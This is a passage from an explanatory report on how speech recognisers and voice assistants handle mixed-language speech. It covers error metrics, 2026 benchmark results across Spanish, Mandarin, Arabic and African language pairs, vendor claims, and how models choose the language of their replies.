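The figures show how often each model named exactly the right languages. The new method helps with new language pairs, but it fails completely on human voices, almost always reporting a single language. The scoring model's results show that training on synthetic speech can carry over to people reading aloud if someone supplies the number of languages, which a live assistant doesn't have. Setting a minimum score for a language to count didn't solve this, because one model gave the second language in human-read speech a probability of around one in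 100 million.

Even with a correct set of languages, an assistant would not know where each one starts in the sentence. Mitsumori and colleagues mainly want the set for sorting training data, which doesn't require that information.

### Why mixed speech is hard

The most basic problem is a lack of mixed-language recordings. The number of language pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of languages, so a model with 70 languages has 2,415 possible pairs, and nobody can collect natural conversations for all of them. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes SwitchLingua, a large collection that has just over 80 hours of audio across 12 languages, whereas Moshi was trained on millions of hours.

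Large collections of web audio contain mixed speech, but it is often mislabelled because developers sort the recordings with tools that assume each one contains a single language. A Spanish-English clip may be labelled Spanish and train a recogniser to treat English words as Spanish. An Apple study, *Code-Switching Detection via Language-Selective Dimensions in Speech Foundation Models* (Chi, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2026), looks for mixed clips directly in the audio. Its method finds the parts of a speech model's internal activity that respond to one particular language, then checks whether the parts for both languages become active in the same clip. Across 14 language pairs, the method scored 0.80, where 1 is perfect, only slightly better than the 0.78 of a conventional network.

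Similar sounds cause errors even when a model has plenty of training data. *Code-switching Speech Recognition Under the Lens* describes a speaker who said "pumping" in a Mandarin conversation, and the recogniser wrote a Mandarin word that sounds the same. Short words are especially ambiguous. Kim and colleagues point out that "ja" exists in more than ten languages, and that "Soul", the music genre, sounds like the Korean name for Seoul. In the clinic call, *no* is a word in both languages, so a model can transcribe it correctly without knowing which language the caller is speaking.

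When a sentence mixes languages with different scripts, the recogniser also has to choose which script to use for each word. An English word in a Persian sentence, for example, may be acceptable in either Latin or Persian letters. Sometimes, though, the recogniser writes most of the text in the wrong script. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (not the English–Yoruba paper), tested eleven live transcription systems on spoken Urdu, which sounds very similar to Hindi. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR wrote 17 of 20 clips mostly in the Hindi script, although the researchers had selected Urdu. An Urdu reader might not be able to read the result even if every word was correct. The clinic doesn't have this problem because Spanish and English share an alphabet, but the shared alphabet also makes errors such as *tus días* harder to spot.

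Live systems also have to choose a language early. The 2017 system that named the language first could use the entire recording before it chose, whereas a live recogniser has heard only a fraction of a second of English when it reaches "the". If it waits for "Tuesday", it will probably get both words right, but the reply comes later. Live recognisers often show provisional text, which they can revise until they finalise it. Mansoor and colleagues note that a system can lose a language because of when it finalises text, not only because of how it handles languages.

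More context can also make recognition worse. The recognisers that Yanuka and colleagues studied had access to the full recording, and the surrounding language caused their errors. A model needs enough audio to recognise the language, but not so much that the rest of the sentence outweighs the phrase it is transcribing.

### What helps

**Synthetic mixed speech.** Developers can join clips from two languages, or have a speech synthesiser read mixed sentences aloud. This provides training data for rare language pairs at low cost. *Adding Robust Code-Switching Capabilities to High Performance Multilingual ASR* (2026) reports improving an already strong recogniser without any real mixed recordings. However, the model may learn what synthetic speech sounds like instead of how people switch languages, and the results of Mitsumori and colleagues suggest that this happens. The sentences can also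 be unnatural. Sheth and colleagues cite human evaluations that rated only 60–65% of such material acceptable.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller and more specific set of recordings, can teach Whisper to follow a change of language. It works best when the new recordings resemble the ones the model will transcribe. Mitsumori and colleagues added natural mixed speech from YouTube and gained little on most of their tests, probably because the clips were noisy and about six times as long as the test recordings. *Towards Truly Multilingual ASR* (2026) found that fine-tuning on one language pair helped only slightly with others.

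A developer can train an expert sub-model for each language or language pair, then either route audio between the sub-models or merge their parameters into one model. Routing again requires the system to choose a language first, which merging avoids. In *Towards Truly Multilingual ASR*, merging improved recognition of new language pairs slightly more than fine-tuning alone, but the gains were still small.

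**Language hints.** An application often knows which languages a caller is likely to use, perhaps from her settings or an earlier call, and can tell the recogniser. The wording of this hint matters a great deal. Kim and colleagues tested three instructions on one-word English recordings, sometimes deliberately naming the wrong language. "Transcribe the following speech segment in", followed by the wrong language, produced characters from an unexpected script in 22.5% of recordings. Telling the model that the speech might contain a mix of the named language and others reduced this to 2.0%, and worked almost as well as the strict wording when the hint was correct. They tested a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer models may respond differently. Their measure also can't detect English written as Spanish in a Spanish-English sentence, because the characters of both languages are allowed.

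The same language setting can have different effects in different commercial products. Mansoor and colleagues played recordings that joined a sentence in English to one in another language, with only English selected. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Deepgram's Nova-3 and a version of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of recordings, which fell to 33–46% when both languages were selected. Six other systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, treated the English setting as a preference and lost the other language in 7–38%. The recordings were not natural mixed speech, because the speaker changed along with the language and there was a short pause at the join. Even so, a clinic with Spanish-speaking callers should select both languages and then test how its system handles them.

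**Local estimates of the language.** Yanuka and colleagues repaired some of the damage without retraining the model. They processed each recording a second time in overlapping two-second windows and, for each sound, replaced the model's overall estimate of the language with the estimate from the surrounding window. This raised the share of distinctive sounds that PhoneticXeus kept in mixed sentences from 14% to 43%, and barely changed its accuracy on speech in one language. Two seconds is a long time in a conversation, and half of each window comes after the sound being processed, so a live assistant would need a version that relies mostly on past audio.

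### What "supports 70 languages" means

A claim about how many languages a model supports can refer to understanding them, answering in them or pronouncing them well, and these counts can differ widely. For example, GPT-Realtime-Translate, a live translation model that OpenAI released on May 7, 2026, translates from more than 70 languages into 13, according to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026).

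According to OpenAI's *Build Live Translation Apps with gpt-realtime-translate*, the model can translate into English, six other European languages (French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish) and six Asian ones (Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese). It accepts Arabic, Swahili and Turkish, among others, as input but cannot produce them as output. A phone call needs one translation session in each direction, so the model could translate an Arabic-speaking patient's words for an English-speaking receptionist but couldn't translate the receptionist's reply into Arabic.

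Some products transcribe speech but don't produce it. Stasimioti (2026), in *Meta Launches Muse Voice Transcribe for Multilingual Transcription*, reports that Meta trained one such model, Muse Voice Transcribe, on more than 70 languages. DeepL's *Supported languages formats and limits* explains that when an outside partner provides the transcription for a language, the system can't detect that language automatically and the user has to specify it. Microsoft's *Language support* lists speech recognition and speech synthesis separately instead of giving a single total, which is more useful to a buyer.

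None of these counts measures pronunciation, and a voice that sounds good in two languages may still mispronounce a mixture of them. Yanuka and colleagues found the same interference in a speech synthesiser. It produced about 71% of the distinctive sounds correctly when it spoke each part of a mixed sentence separately, but 41% when it spoke the sentence whole (again for whichever part came out worse). An assistant that says "*Cancelé* the Tuesday appointment" could therefore choose the right words but pronounce the English ones with Spanish sounds. Treating the two parts as separate windows raised the figure from 41% to 62%. Separating them is easier in synthesis than in recognition, because the text already shows where the language changes.

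The counts don't cover mixed speech either. GPT-Realtime-Translate detects the speaker's language and is meant to leave speech already in the listener's language untranslated. OpenAI says mixed Spanish and English should translate into German as expected, since both parts need translating. It also says translation into English can be choppy because the model may go quiet during the English parts.

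For the clinic caller, those parts include the day of the appointment, so a receptionist listening in English might hear "I want to cancel", then silence, then "not Thursday's". OpenAI advises developers to keep the original audio playing quietly underneath, which would let the receptionist hear "the Tuesday appointment" in the caller's own voice.

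## How accurately do systems transcribe mixed-language speech?

In the main 2026 tests of mixed-language speech, the best systems had error rates of about 2% on Spanish or German mixed with English. The best average error rate across twelve African languages was 36%. Differences in the recordings and in how researchers count errors explain part of that gap.

### Word error rate

Word error rate compares a system's transcript with a reference transcript that researchers treat as correct. A program finds the smallest number of changes that separates the two:

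word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. The clinic caller's sentence, *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves*, has nine words. Here are two invented transcripts of it:

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate | Effect on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
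| *Quiero cancelar the Thursday appointment, no la del jueves* | 1 substitution | 1/9 = 11% | The wrong day |
| *Quiero cancelar Tuesday appointment, no el de jueves* | 1 deletion, 2 substitutions | 3/9 = 33% | None |

In the first transcript, the caller asks the clinic both to cancel Thursday's appointment and to leave it alone. A careful assistant would ask which she meant, since otherwise it might cancel the appointment. Although the second transcript has three times the word error rate and is bad Spanish and bad English, its meaning is clear.

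Real systems with the same word error rate can differ in how often their errors change the meaning. *CoSE-E*, a test of business speech, also measures this with an "answer error rate." A language model writes three questions about the important details in the correct transcript. A second model answers them twice, once from the correct transcript and once from the system's. The answer error rate is the share of questions on which the two answers differ. On Spanish mixed with English, Deepgram's Nova-3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni both had a word error rate of 4.2%, but Nova-3's errors changed 8.8% of the answers and Qwen3-Omni's changed 2.7%.

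An overall error rate can also hide how badly a system handles the second language, because the main language usually supplies most of the words. In *PIER*, Ugan, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained recognisers further on separate recordings of each language. The overall error rate on mixed speech fell, but the error rate on the switched words, those in the second language, rose. They proposed counting errors only on chosen words, such as the switched ones. By that measure, a system that misheard only "Tuesday" among the caller's three English words would have an error rate of 33%.

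*Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant's study of English–Yoruba speech, tested eleven systems on 2,000 short recordings. The lowest word error rate was 66.1%. Three systems often added or repeated text instead of transcribing. The other eight got 33–46% of the English words wrong and at least 96.6% of the Yoruba words. Whisper's overall error rate was lower when the researchers set it to English (71.2%) than when it detected the language itself (74.8%), even though it recognised slightly fewer Yoruba words with the English setting.

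### How mixed is a sentence?

Researchers often describe a collection of mixed speech with the Code-Mixing Index, which *MUTANT* (2023), a collection of mixed Hindi and English text, gives as:

Code-Mixing Index = 100 × (1 − words in the most common language / (all words − words that belong to no language))

Names, abbreviations and hashtags count as belonging to no language. The caller's sentence has six Spanish words and three English ones, so its index is 100 × (1 − 6/9), or 33. Adding the doctor's name would not change the index. A sentence in one language scores 0, and one split evenly between two languages scores 50.

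The index ignores how often the speaker switches languages, a weakness that *Complexity Metric for Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2017) tried to correct. If the caller had said *Quiero cancelar la cita del martes, not Thursday's appointment*, the sentence would still have six Spanish words and three English ones and would still score 33, but it would change language once instead of twice. The I-index captures this difference by measuring the proportion of neighbouring word pairs that change language, as *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (2021) explains. The original sentence scores 2/8, or 0.25, and the new one scores 1/8, or 0.125.

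*AfriSwitch* shows why both measures are useful. Its Swahili and Luganda recordings have almost the same Code-Mixing Index, about 26, but the Swahili clips average 10.3 switches and the Luganda clips 4.0. Part of this difference is due to the Swahili clips being longer, at about 22 seconds on average compared with 12 for Luganda. But the Swahili clips also have more switches per minute, roughly 29 compared with 20.

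The index is also a poor predictor of how hard speech is to transcribe. Across the five systems in *AfriSwitch*, Nigerian Pidgin and Swahili had the same average error rate, 38.4%, although Pidgin's index was 4 and Swahili's was 26. *CoSE-E* tested whether the index predicted errors after accounting for sentence length and the number of switches. The index did so in only 2 of 32 combinations of system and language pair, and not in a consistent direction. The number of switches predicted errors for six of seven systems in French–English, but rarely in the other pairs.

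### One word, several correct spellings

Word error rate measures a system's output against a single reference transcript, but mixed speech often has more than one correct transcript. If a Persian reference has the English word "feature" in Latin letters, writing it in Persian letters counts as much against the system as writing the wrong word.

A difference in script between the reference and the transcript can make a score meaningless. *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice assistant that helps people remember things, reports a word error rate of 77.36% on mixed Hindi and English. The references were in Devanagari, the Hindi script, but the recogniser wrote in Latin letters. The paper therefore treats the figure as an upper bound and not as an error rate for Hindi–English. Traditional and simplified Chinese characters cause a similar problem. In *CoSE-E*, converting traditional characters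 to simplified ones cut the error rate of Google's Gemini 3 Flash on Mandarin–English from 16.7% to 9.0%, while its answer error rate stayed the same.

One remedy is to convert both transcripts to the same script before comparing them, as *SN-WER* (2026) does for Indian languages. The paper recommends reporting the result alongside the ordinary word error rate, because the choice of script still matters to someone reading captions. *Synthetic-to-Real Code-Switched ASR* (2026), which tests Nepali–English podcasts, reports script errors separately. Its "script confusion rate" is the proportion of words for which the system substituted a word in the other script.

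Another remedy is to accept more than one transcript. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) had three people independently transcribe each of 5,050 Hindi recordings. The three versions differed for 75.5% of the recordings, even after the team removed punctuation and annotation marks. Ten recognisers averaged 24.80% errors against a single transcript and 17.76% when a word could match any of the three, so more than a quarter of the apparent errors were acceptable alternatives. The recognisers ranked in the same order under both methods.

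Abdoli and colleagues argue that word error rate exaggerates the differences between systems in Arabic and Persian about threefold. They also used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two transcripts using a language model's numerical representations of their words. On Egyptian Arabic, Google's Chirp 3 had a word error rate 46.6 percentage points higher than ElevenLabs' Scribe v2, but its BERTScore was only 0.135 lower. However, the two measures have different scales. A perfect transcript has a BERTScore of 1, but a useless one can still get about 0.7. For example, Azure turned an Egyptian sentence about committing code before a deadline into a jumble that included "Dallas" and "Liquid" but still scored 0.678. If the useful range runs from about 0.7 to 1, a difference of 0.135 is nearly half of it, and the two measures roughly agree.

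A small spelling difference can be a real error. In Yoruba, *igba* can mean "two hundred", "calabash", "time" or "garden egg", depending on marks that show tone and vowel quality. *AfriSwitch* keeps these marks when it scores transcripts, so its error rates for Yoruba and Igbo look higher than those from tests that remove them. Removing the marks makes little difference when a system is weak in Yoruba. Okocha and Grant found that it changed most of the better systems' scores by less than half a point, because even those systems hardly ever got a Yoruba word right.

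### What the 2026 benchmarks found

The three main benchmarks cover different languages and kinds of recording:

| | *AfriSwitch* | Abdoli and colleagues | *CoSE-E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | 16 African languages and varieties | Egyptian Arabic, Saudi Arabic, Persian and German, each with English | Spanish, French, Canadian French, German and Mandarin, each with English |
| Audio | 61.36 hours from YouTube and podcasts | 1,200 sentences that native speakers performed from transcripts | 1,212 synthetic sentences about HR and IT support |
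| Systems | 5, on 12 of the varieties | 5 commercial systems | 8 |
| Lowest word error rate | 35.93% on average (Sahara V2.5) | 13.2% on average (Scribe v2) | 2.2–4.1% on the European pairs (Scribe v2), 4.0% on Mandarin (Qwen3-Omni) |

*AfriSwitch* is the only one of the three that uses spontaneous speech. The word error rates for its five systems were:

| | Average | Best language | Worst language |
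|---|---|---|---|
| Sahara V2.5 (Intron) | 35.93% | 24.58% (Amharic) | 49.30% (Zulu) |
| Omnilingual LLM 7B (Meta) | 51.46% | 30.43% (Afrikaans) | 85.33% (Luganda) |
| Gemini 3.6 (Google) | 55.05% | 36.44% (Swahili) | 95.97% (Luganda) |
| ElevenLabs | 56.48% | 26.04% (Afrikaans) | 90.73% (Luganda) |
| Sahara V2 (Intron) | 59.90% | 34.52% (Akan) | 89.95% (Luganda) |

Even the best result in this table has about one error for every four words. A live assistant might do worse, because the researchers told every system the main language of each recording in advance. The figures for Luganda and Afrikaans are less certain than the others because they come from only 1.21 and 0.68 hours of audio, respectively. The researchers labelled the English words in each transcript but didn't report a separate error rate for them, so the results don't show how well any system handled switches between languages.

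Abdoli and colleagues deliberately chose difficult sentences, so error rates are probably lower in everyday speech. Scribe v2 had an average error rate of 13.2%, compared with 38.6% for OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, 39.4% for Chirp 3 and 43.6% for Azure. German was much easier than Arabic or Persian, with error rates of 1.8% for Scribe v2, 4.1% for Chirp 3 and 5.0% for Nova-3, which doesn't support the other three language pairs.

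They also report that the gap between systems widened as the sentences got harder. The error rates of Scribe v2 and Chirp 3 differed by 2.4 points in the easiest quarter of sentences and 41.5 points in the hardest. However, the difficulty score depended heavily on whether a sentence contained two scripts, so no German sentence could score above 4 out of 10. A quarter of the sentences were German, and the error rates in the easiest quarter are almost identical to those for German. Much of the apparent effect of difficulty is therefore a difference between German and the other languages.

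The low error rates in *CoSE-E* come from clean synthetic speech, without background noise, hesitations or phone-line audio. ElevenLabs software generated the speech, which may have given the company's own recogniser, Scribe v2, an advantage. Scribe v2 also came first on Abdoli and colleagues' recordings of human speakers, so this probably doesn't explain its whole lead. The four leading systems did not differ significantly in answer error rate. Whisper came last by a wide margin because it translated much of the speech into English. Its word error rate on Mandarin–English was 149%. Rates above 100% are possible because a system can output more words than the speaker said.

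ElevenLabs' recogniser had error rates of 2.2%, 13.2% and 56.5% on different benchmarks, so no single figure describes how accurately it transcribes mixed speech.

### How much harder is mixed speech than a single language?

*AfriSwitch* reports that every system did much worse on mixed speech than in published tests of the same languages. Those tests used different recordings, so mixing may not be the only cause. Podcast conversation is harder to transcribe than someone reading aloud in a quiet room, whatever the language.

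*CoSE-E* allows a fairer comparison because it includes the same requests in English, in the other language and in a mixture of the two. Mixing significantly increased word error rate in 39 of the 62 comparisons that did not involve Whisper. The increase was about 2 to 5 percentage points for the three strongest systems and reached 7 to 10 points for weaker ones on the harder language pairs. Part of the increase may have occurred because the researchers told the systems which language to expect in the single-language recordings but not in the mixed ones.

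Most of the extra errors did not make the answers worse. The answer error rate rose significantly in only 15% of the comparisons. The harmful errors often involved identifiers such as computer names and email addresses. In one French–English request, every system garbled two computer names that it had transcribed correctly in both single-language versions, turning "host-2854" into strings such as "host2win54". When mixing languages introduced an error in an identifier, the answers got worse about 40% of the time, compared with about 5% otherwise. An appointment number or a doctor's surname might be equally vulnerable in the clinic call.

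Pulikodan and colleagues compared English and Hindi words within the same recordings, so differences in speaker or background noise can't explain the results. They accepted English words in either script. Every system substituted the wrong word more often for English than for Hindi, but the gap varied. Chirp 3's substitution rate was 10.2% for Hindi and 12.8% for English, while Shrutam, an open Hindi recogniser, had rates of 12.8% and 28.3%. The English words may also have been inherently harder to recognise, since speakers tend to borrow technical terms and nouns rather than words like "the".

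### Does training for African languages matter more than size?

*AfriSwitch* concludes that Africa-targeted training predicts accuracy better than a model's size or the number of languages it covers. All three authors work for Intron, which makes both Sahara systems and sells speech technology to hospitals, courts and financial companies. They have published the recordings and transcripts, so other researchers can repeat the test, but have not released the spelling rules they wrote for each language.

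Sahara V2.5 has a large lead. It made fewer errors than every other company's system in 10 of the 12 languages. The exceptions were Zulu, where Omnilingual made fewer, and Afrikaans, where ElevenLabs made slightly fewer. But Sahara V2 was also trained to target African languages, and it had the highest average error rate of the five systems, so that targeting can't be enough on its own.

Training on mixed speech may explain the difference between the two versions. According to IT-Online, V2.5 introduced recognition of mixed speech for 12 African languages. The older model's results fit this explanation. Sahara V2 came last on mixed speech in one Intron test, but it came first in *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026), where the same three Intron researchers used conversational speech in 14 African languages that they had not selected for mixing. Its average word error rate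 there was 23.78%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 32.13%. However, the researchers used their best-performing model to flag suspect recordings for checking and possible removal, which could have favoured that model.

The evidence on model size is weaker still. *AfriSwitch* includes only one size of Omnilingual and describes Sahara V2.5 as far smaller without giving its size. Awobade and colleagues isolated the effect better by testing three sizes of a related Omnilingual model. The average error rate fell from 39.20% with 300 million parameters to 33.91% with 1 billion and 32.20% with 7 billion. In Hausa, however, the largest model's error rate was 50.22%, compared with 36.63% for the middle one.

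There is better evidence from outside Intron that targeted training helps with African languages in general. Microsoft Research's *Paza* project further trained three existing models, including a version of Whisper, on six Kenyan languages, and all three became more accurate. Because each model was compared with its own earlier version, the improvement is much easier to attribute to training than a difference between companies' products would be. The project didn't test mixed speech separately, so its results don't show how much training on single languages helps when people switch between them.

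### Company claims and outside results

When Intron launched Sahara V2.5, it claimed an average word error rate of 34.3% on mixed-language African speech, compared with 53.8% for Gemini 3.6. *AfriSwitch* reports slightly higher rates for both systems, at 35.93% and 55.05%, but the gap is about 19 points in both cases. *AfriSwitch* is also Intron's research, so it does not independently confirm the company's claim.

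WeeTracker's *A Nigerian Startup’s Newest Model Is Crushing OpenAI And Google* reports Intron's bolder claim that the previous version, Sahara V2, was 68.6% better than leading models at transcribing African names and similar terms. On sentences containing names, Awobade and colleagues found that Sahara V2 made 27% fewer errors than Gemini 3 Flash, with error rates of 23.11% and 31.72%. That test used a different measure and a newer competitor, but it suggests a much smaller lead.

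Intron also cites outside tests by Gooey.AI, a company that combines AI models from different developers. IT-Online reports that these tests found Sahara better in five of seven Nigerian languages. The results are more mixed in Gooey.AI's own summary, *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*, which discusses three Nigerian languages. The best result in Igbo came from a combination of models that included Intron's recogniser, but the best in Nigerian Fulfulde used Omnilingual, and the summary doesn't name the recogniser used for the best Hausa result. The tests scored answers to spoken health questions, not transcripts of mixed speech, so they can't confirm Intron's claim about switching between languages.

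Deepgram claims that Nova-3 follows a speaker's switches between languages, and its word error rates support this reasonably well. They were 5.0% on Abdoli and colleagues' German–English sentences and 4.2% on the Spanish–English ones in *CoSE-E*. But its answer error rate on the Spanish–English sentences was 8.8%, the highest of the eight systems, compared with 7.3% for Whisper. For the clinic, the answer error rate matters more than the word error rate, because the lost details could include the day of the appointment.

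None of the three benchmarks tested GPT-Live or Gemini 4 Live, so there is no independent result to check OpenAI's claim of progress on mixed-language conversation against. Testing these models would require a different method, because a speech-to-speech model may not produce a transcript to score.

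## Does the assistant still answer correctly, and in the right language?

Most speech models answer far fewer questions correctly when the questions mix two languages, although the strongest model in the published tests loses much less accuracy than the others. Even leading text models often reply in the wrong language when a mainly English request contains a few words of another language.

### Mandarin questions with English in them

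Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CS3-Bench*, tested seven speech-to-speech models on spoken Mandarin questions that contain some English. The test has two parts:

- **Knowledge:** 362 questions with factual answers. The researchers translated English questions into Mandarin and kept only those that are hard to phrase without any English. They also prepared an all-English version for comparison.
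- **Open conversation:** 200 everyday requests on topics such as technology and health. A language model rated the relevance of each reply out of five, and the researchers counted a score above three as a sign that the model had understood.

| | Knowledge, all English | Knowledge, mixed | Relative drop | Open requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VocalNet-ML | 77.1% | 26.2% | 66% | 64.5% |
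| GLM-4-Voice | 61.6% | 28.2% | 54% | 73.5% |
| VITA-Audio | 49.5% | 37.0% | 25% | 74.5% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 67.7% | 37.9% | 44% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 76.8% | 42.0% | 45% | 83.0% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 79.8% | 51.4% | 36% | 87.5% |
| Kimi-Audio | 80.4% | 52.8% | 34% | 81.0% |

A model can have a small relative drop and still do poorly on mixed questions. VITA-Audio had the smallest drop because it also did poorly in English, and Kimi-Audio answered many more of the mixed questions correctly.

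The drops may also overstate the effect of mixing. The mixed questions are mainly in Mandarin but are compared with English ones, and some of these models may answer less accurately in Mandarin. On other tests, VocalNet-ML answered 58% of spoken English knowledge questions correctly but only 35–51% of Mandarin ones. An all-Mandarin version would be a better baseline, but the researchers deliberately chose questions that are awkward to ask entirely in Mandarin.

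### Training a model on mixed questions

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve VocalNet-ML, the model with the largest drop. They used one language model to replace some words in Chinese conversations with English and another to check that the results were plausible, which gave them 19,400 mixed conversations. They also added 24,000 examples of speech translation between the two languages.

They tested two training methods on top of this data. In "chain of recognition", the model first lists up to four English words it recognized in the question, and the system discards this list before speaking. In "keyword highlighting", the model puts special markers around English words in its reply to signal a change of language to the part that produces speech.

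| Training | Knowledge, mixed | Open requests understood |
|---|---|---|
| Original VocalNet-ML | 26.2% | 64.5% |
| Translation examples | 29.0% | 68.5% |
| Mixed conversations | 37.9% | 89.5% |
| Both kinds of data | 42.0% | 86.0% |
| Both, with chain of recognition | 43.4% | 86.5% |
| Both, with keyword highlighting | 46.1% | 84.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the data. Chain of recognition added only five correct answers out of 362, and keyword highlighting added 15. Using both methods together made the results worse, probably because the English words in a question often differ from those in its answer. The paper's abstract reports 46.13% on knowledge and 86.5% on open requests, but the two figures come from different versions of the model.

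Some of the gain came from the model getting better at answering questions in general, as the extra data also raised VocalNet-ML's score on spoken English questions from 58% to 67%. Even after this training, it answered fewer mixed-language questions correctly than Kimi-Audio did without it.

### Does the drop persist in newer models?

*VocalBench-zh* (2025) repeated the test on 14 models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni scored 93.9% on the English questions and 85.4% on the mixed ones, a relative drop of 9%. It also understood 96.5% of the open requests. The other 13 models lost between 25% and 66% of their English accuracy. Qwen3-Omni is much larger than most of them, which may explain part of its lead.

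A separate speech recogniser did not prevent the drop. A cascaded system made of Whisper, the text model Qwen3-8B and a speech synthesiser fell from 72% to 49%. VocalNet2-8B, a speech-to-speech model based on the same text model, fell from 74% to 49%. A recogniser that handles mixed speech better than Whisper might have helped the cascaded system.

GPT-Live and Gemini 4 Live appear to have no published results on this test. The nearest evidence for recent commercial systems comes from *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and Grok Voice on 4,500 simulated customer-service calls in six languages. The systems completed nearly as many tasks in Hindi as in English, and one of the simulated Hindi callers speaks fast "Hinglish", a mixture of Hindi and English. This is encouraging, but the Hindi results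 combine her calls with those of a caller who doesn't speak Hinglish.

### Did it mishear the question, or fail to use what it knows?

Suppose the clinic's caller asks *¿Puedo tomar coffee antes del blood test?* ("Can I have coffee before the blood test?"). The assistant might mishear "coffee", or it might recognize every word but give a worse answer than it would to the same question in Spanish. Training on more recordings of mixed-language speech might fix the mishearing but not the worse answer.

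Liu and colleagues consider misheard English words a primary cause of wrong answers in CS3-Bench, especially when the words are rare names. Their test can't confirm this, because every question is spoken and the score depends only on the answer. A study could separate the causes by asking the same questions in one language and in a mixture, both as text and as speech. These scores are invented:

| | One language | Mixed | Loss from mixing |
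|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Speech | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

The first row covers text, which a model can't mishear, so the five-point loss there must come from trouble with the mixed language itself. The other 11 points of the loss in speech come from processing the audio. The single-language column is necessary because models often do worse in speech even when nobody mixes languages.

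The answer error rate in *CoSE-E* isolates the effect of the recogniser's errors. With the paper's four best recognisers, only 2–6% of answers changed. However, the questions ask about details in the request itself, so they don't test whether a model can use knowledge it learned in another language.

*Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026) tests that more directly, with written questions in 16 varieties of mixed language. The models still had trouble reasoning about the questions, so better speech recognition alone would not solve the problem. The two studies use different languages and questions, and neither shows which cause matters more in a live conversation.

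A third cause of errors is confusion over the order of names. In Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, task completion was 14.7 points lower in Korean than in English and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin, largely because the assistants failed to find customers' records. The callers gave their family name first, as is usual in both languages, but the assistants often entered it as the given name. GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini found the exact record in 81–85% of English calls, compared with 60–74% of Mandarin calls and 26–56% of Korean ones. A clinic's assistant could hear a patient's name correctly and still make this mistake.

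### Which language should the reply be in?

People who mix languages seldom say which one they want the reply in. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and found that only 45 specified a language for the reply. Many of those were translation requests.

The researchers then asked native speakers which language they would expect for the answer to written questions such as "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트?" (warm-up set). They kept the questions on which at least two annotators agreed, and the expected language was the question's main language, which is English in this example. For over 92% of these questions, the annotators said they would feel uncomfortable with a reply in the other language or would reject it.

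The models had a strong bias away from English. When Korean was the main language, they replied in Korean more than 99% of the time. When users spoke mainly English with a few Korean nouns, Gemini 3 Pro replied in English only 22% of the time and GPT-5.1 only 24%. GPT-5.1 replied in English 9% of the time when questions mixed Chinese into English. All the models could reply in the right language almost every time if the user named it, so they had trouble working out which language the user wanted, not using it.

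CS3-Bench tested only the easier direction, because all of its questions had Mandarin as the main language. Its models replied mainly in Mandarin at least 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues took this as evidence that choosing a language was largely solved, but that may not hold in the harder direction.

Oh and colleagues found that the models relied on superficial clues, such as how much of the question was in each script and which language the last word was in. The clinic caller's original sentence, *Quiero cancelar the Tuesday appointment, no la del jueves*, is easy to judge by such clues because it is mostly Spanish and ends in Spanish. If she said "I want to cancel *la cita del martes*", the main language would be English but the last word would be Spanish, and a model that relied on the last word might reply in Spanish. This is a guess about speech based on tests of text, and newer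 models may behave differently.

An assistant could choose its reply language in several ways:

| Rule | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the caller's mixture | May sound familiar to people who mix languages every day | Models often mispronounce mixed speech, and mixing habits differ between communities |
| Use the main language | Matches what the annotators in *OLA* expected | Some sentences have no clear main language |
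| Follow a setting | Predictable, and protects against accidental switches | The setting may be wrong or out of date, or several people may share a phone |

The best default is probably to answer in the main language and keep terms the caller used, such as "appointment". Oh and colleagues didn't count such terms as errors. If the caller asks for a particular language, her request should override both the default and the setting. The evidence for this default is limited, because the annotators judged single written questions, and a caller may want something different after several minutes of conversation.

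The right language for an answer can depend more on the task than on the main language of the request. When someone asked in Korean for a summary of an English passage, the annotators expected a Korean answer, but when the request was to correct an English draft, they expected the corrected draft in English. The models chose the expected language in only 58–68% of such cases. A caller who asks in Spanish for help with an English message to her employer would presumably want the message in English.

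Instructions helped some models much more than others. A written rule about main languages raised Gemini 3 Pro's share of correct English replies from 22% to 96.5%, but GPT-5.1's only from 24% to 41%. Adding four examples then lowered GPT-5.1's share to 17%. Telling the models to decide on a language before answering often made the results worse, because they chose the wrong language and then answered in it. Developers who write a rule like this need to test it on the model they plan to use.

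Training helped more consistently with short mixed questions. Oh and colleagues trained an open model on 1,079 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair in the right language and the other in the wrong language. The share of correct replies to mainly English questions containing Korean rose from 57% to 66%. For questions containing Chinese, which was not in the training pairs, the share rose from 32% to 49%.

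### Ignoring a switch, or switching when nobody asked

An assistant can fail to switch languages when the caller does, or switch by mistake because of an accent, a foreign name or background noise. Making one error less likely tends to make the other more likely.

When a model ignores a language switch, the error can be hard to notice because the output may still be fluent. In the English–Yoruba tests, Okocha and Grant found that audio language models frequently translated or summarised Yoruba in English instead of transcribing it. Such a transcript would give an assistant little basis for replying in Yoruba.

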